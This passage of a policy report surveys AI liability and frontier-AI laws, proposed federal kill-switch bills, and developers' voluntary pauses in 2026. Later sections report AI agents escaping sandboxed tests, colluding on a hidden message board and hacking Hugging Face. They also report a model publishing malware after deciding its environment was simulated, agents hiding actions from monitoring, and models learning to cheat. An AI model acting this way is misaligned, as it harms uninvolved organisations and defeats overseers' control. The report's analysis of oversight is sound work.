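On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties matter most for external harm because they never agreed to any developer's terms. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

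Senators were also negotiating a broader bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Most American liability law is state law, so if the bill also replaced ordinary claims in state courts, it could leave some victims with fewer rights than they have now.

Developers can shift responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term does not stop someone outside the contract from suing the provider, but the provider may then try to recover the damages from its customer. If a small business has to cover them, it may be unable to pay, and the provider has less reason to make its AI safe. The AI LEAD Act would make terms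 that unreasonably limit a developer's liability unenforceable.

None of these proposals had become law by early November. Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and was in recess until after the midterm elections. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Crowell & Moring see support for AI legislation in both parties, but consider its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress.

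A wider right to sue would help most with harm that developers can afford to pay for, since it would not give any developer the money to pay for a catastrophe.

### European law

The European Union has gone further on liability for defective products than on liability for negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims prove negligence, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

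The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove.

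The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but only individuals can claim under it. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, a patient injured as a result might have a claim. The hospital would have to rely on its contracts and on national negligence law, which the withdrawn directive was meant to make easier to use.

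## Are public rules keeping pace with frontier AI?

Safety rules can bind a developer even if it could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. By December 2026, California and the European Union had such rules in force for frontier developers, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable. New York's rules take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its own by January 2028.

### The rules in force and on their way

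California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before they make a new model available to others, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

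New York and Illinois copied much of this, including the definition of a catastrophic risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it means a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

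None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be. The developer sets its own thresholds and describes its safeguards in a framework that it must then follow. A state can punish a developer for breaking its framework or misleading the public about it, but probably not for writing a lenient one. Wilson Sonsini points out that the New York and Illinois laws both rule out private lawsuits, so victims cannot enforce them.

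New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act could become stricter without a new statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the office may consider further reporting duties and that large developers will fund the office.

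Illinois has the only American AI law that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law rather than the safety of the models, so a developer with a weak safety framework could pass. Chemical companies could similarly satisfy Responsible Care, their industry's self-regulation program, by saving paper.

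California passed two more laws in September 2026, but neither copies Illinois's audit requirement. One creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The other, SB 813, requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. Latham & Watkins expect qualified auditors to be scarce, so California's criteria may be most useful to developers who need an auditor for Illinois.

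The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

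| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
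| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

The American fines are too small to deter much by themselves. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and no firm would spend $50 million on the precaution described earlier just to avoid it. For a company with Microsoft's 2025 revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be about $8.5 billion.

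The state laws also leave out many near-misses. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers therefore might not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, even though regulators could learn a lot from the incident.

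### What Congress has proposed

Several bills would give the federal government the power to stop a dangerous model, which the states lack. None had become law by late November, as Tam notes. The table compares four of the main proposals.

| Proposal | When the government could step in | What it could do | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
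| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident has already happened | Order the company to cut off users or shut the model down | Overrides only state laws on public records |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The government judges a model unsafe | Block its release, subject to challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A model poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage | Ask a federal judge to halt the model | Overrides some state AI laws |

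The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. All would have to report incidents, including any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also need a yearly compliance audit. Those with $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

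Under the bill, a model is "good enough" to pass if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to estimate both, including the very small probabilities that experts dispute. A verifier could also approve a model that mainly benefited its customers while the risk fell on everyone else.

If a verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order lasting up to 90 days and renewable only after a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

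The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after an incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. This exclusion could matter a great deal, because in July an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such a case.

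The Kill Switch Act also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exclude a new model during its first months on sale, although the department could revise the definition. Even a covered company might find it profitable to disobey. If a model made $50 million a day in profit and the fine for ignoring an order was $20 million a day, the company would still make $30 million a day by keeping the model running. The government would have to go to court to stop the company.

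Senate negotiators want developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests, and no text had appeared by mid-September. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require testing, published safety plans and regular outside evaluation. The government could halt a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

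The Democratic victories in November have changed the prospects of some bills more than others. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, joins the House Democratic leadership in January. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Crowell & Moring describe a much more restrictive bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

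### Eighteen months and 4.5 doublings

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the signing of the Illinois law to 6 July 2026, eighteen months before its audits begin. Eighteen months is quick for a new kind of regulation. The United States took more than twenty years to go from its first limits on leaded petrol to the ban.

AI models change faster than petrol did. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it, then finds the length at which a model has a 50% success rate. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold in eighteen months (4.5 doublings). If the trend held, a model that could manage one-hour tasks when the governor signed the law would have a successor that could manage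 23-hour tasks when the audits began.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. The table applies both figures to periods in the American laws and bills.

| Period | Where it appears | Growth if lengths double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident reports in New York and Illinois | 1.02-fold | 1.01-fold |
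| 45 days | Provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | Longest gap between a licensed verifier's reports | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | Framework reviews in Illinois | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | Signing of the Illinois law to its first audits | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 2 years | Threshold reviews in the FRONTIER Act | 64-fold | 11-fold |

These growth figures show how outdated a regulator's knowledge of models could become between reviews, but not how much more harm the newer models would do. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, where a program can check the answer, and a model that completes a longer coding task isn't necessarily better at making a virus. A 50% success rate may be of little use to a company that needs reliable work but excellent for an attacker, because an agent that fails to break into one hospital can try another.

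A rule about process can still apply after those changes. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours covers a model that works alone for a month as well as one that works for an hour. SB 53 does not name a particular test, so a developer can replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature. But a rule that named one dangerous model would soon be out of date, as a ban on PFOA alone would have been.

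But some parts of these laws depend on today's technology, especially the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A developer that trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations is covered today, but a year later another developer could match that model with half as many calculations and avoid all three state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies from new burdens, but officials could not use this power to cover powerful models that take less computing to train.

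The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review the rules for developers' frameworks every year, and to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. But officials would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers could wait another year after the first licence before an assessment began. If both used all of that time, the first assessment would begin at least eighteen months after the law passed.

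Governments can move much faster with powers they already have. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This suggests that delay is mainly a problem for new laws and institutions. An official who already has the authority can act within days if told of the danger in time. But export controls are meant to restrict who gets a technology, not to assess its safety, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would allow emergency decisions about catastrophic risk only through a new procedure.

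### How much do developers shape the rules?

Developers may use what they know to keep the rules weak. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, thirteen advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mainly worried that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The interviews are useful early evidence of how companies might influence policy, but they cannot show that this influence changed any law.

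Political spending on AI has grown. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new group of political committees called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour what it considers excessive state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. As with climate policy, the industry is divided, so it is hard to tell from total spending whether the money favoured stronger or weaker regulation.

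The most contested question has been whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, even though large technology companies had supported the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order did not repeal those laws, and Illinois passed its audit law seven months later. Companies and their allies have influence, but they have also lost some important policy disputes.

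New York's law is a better candidate for weak capture. According to MultiState, the first version of the RAISE bill required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final law "narrower and less punitive" than the version that passed in June 2025. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the change in the developers' favour is clear, and Illinois's later decision to require audits suggests that the idea was workable. But evidence that developers caused the change is missing, and legislators might have dropped the audits because they doubted that anyone was qualified to do them.

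On a more generous reading, developers supply expertise the state lacks. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models, while the federal centre that tests them has a small budget. Lawmakers who refused to talk to developers would probably write worse rules. Anthropic's draft borrows language from California's laws, so an industry proposal can also bring standards set by a state legislature to federal lawmakers. SB 813 uses developers' knowledge sensibly by requiring the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so each company must make its case to people who can spot a weak argument.

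Developers' expertise gives them a good claim to advise on how to test a model, but a much weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should accept or when the government may intervene. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before halting a model, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. A judge could protect developers from an arbitrary or political order. However, the company has an interest in that protection, because an order that no judge had approved just cut it off from some of its models' customers. Legislators should therefore treat its advice on this point more cautiously than its advice on testing.

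Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that one national standard would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. Replacing state duties with federal ones that are at least as strict would save developers some paperwork with little loss of safety. But a federal law that also prevented states from adding new duties would block the governments that have updated their rules fastest. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws within about nine months of one another, while Congress passed none. A federal minimum would let states keep adding duties, although developers would still have to comply with stricter state laws.

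### Foreign developers and copied models

A developer cannot escape most of these rules just by moving its headquarters. The EU AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. In the United States, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard because developers offer the same models across the country. A company that left California to avoid SB 53 would probably still have to comply if it wanted Californian customers. Like Europe's border charge on steel, these rules apply based on where the product is sold.

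One jurisdiction can also accept another's rules. Illinois will treat developers as complying with its law if they meet a federal standard that the state considers equivalent. A separate Illinois bill would accept a developer's agreement to be bound by safety requirements under the EU AI Act. Accepting other jurisdictions' rules lowers the cost of complying in several places, but it depends on each jurisdiction keeping its standard strict.

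Market access is a weak tool when the danger comes from a model that is not sold. A developer in a country with no frontier AI law might use a powerful model only for its own research and lose control of it, and the model could then attack computers anywhere. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act address part of this problem by requiring regular risk summaries for models that large developers use internally, but neither could compel reports from a foreign laboratory that does no business in the United States.

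Open-weight models create a different regulatory gap because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so other people can run copies. A government can order the developer to stop offering the model, but the developer can't delete copies that others have already downloaded. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

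Suppose American rules keep every closed model from helping people break into hospital networks, but a foreign open-weight model can give the same help three months later. The rules have then only delayed the harm. The delay is valuable if hospitals can repair their systems in two months, but much less so if repairs take two years. It may be longer than three months in practice, because developers of open-weight models can learn from closed ones, so slowing the development of closed models may also slow open-weight models.

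Governments have tried to control chips instead, which are harder to copy than weights. These rules have also changed with commercial pressure. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. The department did not address this leakage until November 2026.

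No agreement between the United States and China yet limits what either country's developers may build. In September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel can help both governments even if neither trusts the other to limit its developers, because a warning about an escaped agent is useful to the country whose computers the agent might reach next. An agreement to slow AI development would be much harder to sustain, for the same reasons that a climate treaty is hard to sustain.

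## How far have AI developers restrained themselves?

In 2026, AI agents escaped from several developers' tests and broke into other people's computers. No American law limited how dangerous a model could be, so the developers mostly decided for themselves how much work to stop. The conditions for voluntary restraint were unusually good because only a few companies built such models, some of their leaders had warned about the danger for years, and many of their employees wanted more caution.

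### What the agents did and who noticed

The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR found in its August investigation that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on their own message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

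Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. It found three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems. The earliest dated from April, so the company had missed it for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a testing environment run by another organization was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told the models that they had no connection. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which Anadolu Agency reported had run on 15 systems. The model had recognized that this would be an attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was simulated.

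Other developers had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also escaped from sealed test environments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

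The agents broke into organizations that had no part in the tests but had to deal with the intrusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack "minimal", but he is more worried about future attacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the July attack was the kind of near-miss for which Weil would award punitive damages.

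### What the developers held back

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's August post describe most of the work the two companies stopped over the summer. The table adds later steps and one that Anthropic took in the spring. Training environments are the tasks a model practises on, and pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of data.

| Developer | What it held back | Reason | How long |
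|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | Flaws that taught models to cheat | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | A larger training run for future versions of its Astra model | The Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | Its models' break-ins | Resumed by 31 August |
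| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet in September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

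Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, after using teams of agents to look for ways out of its own systems. The agents found several, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and announced the restart three weeks later.

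### Did they act before the harm?

Most of the pauses followed an incident, but OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, then unreleased, because of what the model might be able to do. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI told the public the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to promise to slow one of its own models over hacking risks.

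OpenAI kept this finding from the public for about a day, whereas DuPont kept its findings about PFOA from the public for decades. The favourable reading of 2026 relies heavily on this difference, since developers learned what their models could do before any regulator did, disclosed it, and acted within weeks, while Congress was still debating bills.

However, the developers were much worse at noticing what their models had already done. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew who was behind it. Casar's office saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught its three incidents. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, but it admits that this effort missed tests run by outsiders. In a later assessment, it also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no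 warning of such severe misbehaviour. A firm can't correct a harm it hasn't noticed, so the argument that firms know first is more convincing for dangerous abilities than for accidents.

The incidents also showed that the developers protected the public less well from their own tests than from misuse by their customers. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Both companies had deliberately switched off such safeguards to measure what the models could do, which made isolating the test environments much more important. Anthropic found that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence.

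### What did restraint cost?

Delaying a release costs a developer less if its rivals delay too. Suppose a new model would earn $10 billion a year for two years, until better models replaced it. If every developer releases a month late, the better models also arrive a month late. The developer earns the same money a month later, which costs it about $150 million at an interest rate of 10%. If it delays alone, it loses a month of sales, or about $830 million.

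OpenAI's two general training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the earlier one covered only some of its advanced training. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company's warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger sacrifice, because its release was only weeks away. But business customers might not have wanted a model that could exceed its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.

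Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of a firm acting without an incident forcing it to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continued. Friedman would not have objected to the part of this work that protects Anthropic's own property, such as making its model weights harder to steal.

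Neither company stopped releasing new models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public.

The best evidence on Anthropic's overall speed comes from METR, which studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Most of that year came before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the finding doesn't show that his later measures failed, but it helps gauge their effect. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, it would still improve its models almost 1.8 times as fast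 as before if it kept up its new speed for the rest.

### What have they promised?

Over the summer, many AI company employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for developers to coordinate on how fast they advance. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed too. The letter did not commit any company to slow down.

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. First, each developer would give independent evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, since the others depend on other people. Amodei did not propose a halt to training. He wanted laws, but argued in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s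 3 steps to pace AI development* that companies should also set standards among themselves because laws take time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a developer's own tests.

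Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have a board committee review the results. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

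The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with the White House on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January. They "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the end of January.

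### Who can check?

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and cannot see user data, legal matters or the design of the models. Anthropic can ask METR to black out information in categories agreed in advance, but it cannot forbid publication. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models.

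Such limits can matter. In METR's separate study of Anthropic's speed, the company's redactions prevented it from publishing its more detailed estimates.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised.

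Outside evaluators have found flaws that a developer had missed. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported in October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it used, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. OpenAI wrote the policy that defines a Critical model, ran the main tests on Astra, and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Evaluators can embarrass a company that decides badly, which may matter a good deal if it needs to recruit scarce researchers.

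### Did rivals follow?

Amodei's case for building frontier AI at all depends on rivals copying good behaviour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that he asks new employees who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Outside evaluation has spread in roughly this way. On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and within three weeks six companies had signed an accord that includes a weaker form of external auditing.

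Slowing down has been much less common. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited his company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On this view, each developer can decide when its own model needs more work. That may be enough for a fault that affects one product, but it does not address Amodei's concern that competition makes every developer move faster than it otherwise would.

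Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company pledged to pause training if its models became too powerful for its safety measures. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge in a new version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The first of its three break-ins came about two months later.

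One serious argument for the change is that total risk may rise if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place, just as closing a fairly clean factory can increase pollution. But when two developers are level, neither has a lead, so neither would pause under this rule, even though developers have the most reason to cut corners in a close race. A promise by each to pause if the other does would avoid this problem. They would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and probably help from the government, since Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

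A coordinated slowdown could also benefit the leading company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. That is a reason not to let Anthropic set everyone else's limit, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere or wrong.

### Can the restraint last?

In November, Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait, which it may extend. It can use the new model for safety research in the meantime. The gap between the two periods roughly indicates how much more restraint a firm will accept when its rivals have to accept it too.

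A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If each model depended on the previous one's help, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need only six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits total 12 weeks.

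The record supports much of the unfavourable reading of 2026, which is that the developers' restraint was brief and that they defined it themselves and can withdraw it. Most of the pauses ended within weeks, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one important promise. California's law makes a company follow its safety framework, but the company can leave its more demanding promises out of that framework. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

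Some of the changes will be harder to reverse. The security flaws that both companies repaired will stay repaired, and a company that dismissed its evaluators would have to explain why. Even so, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In January, Anthropic will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining its next model. METR can publish a different opinion but can't overrule the decision.
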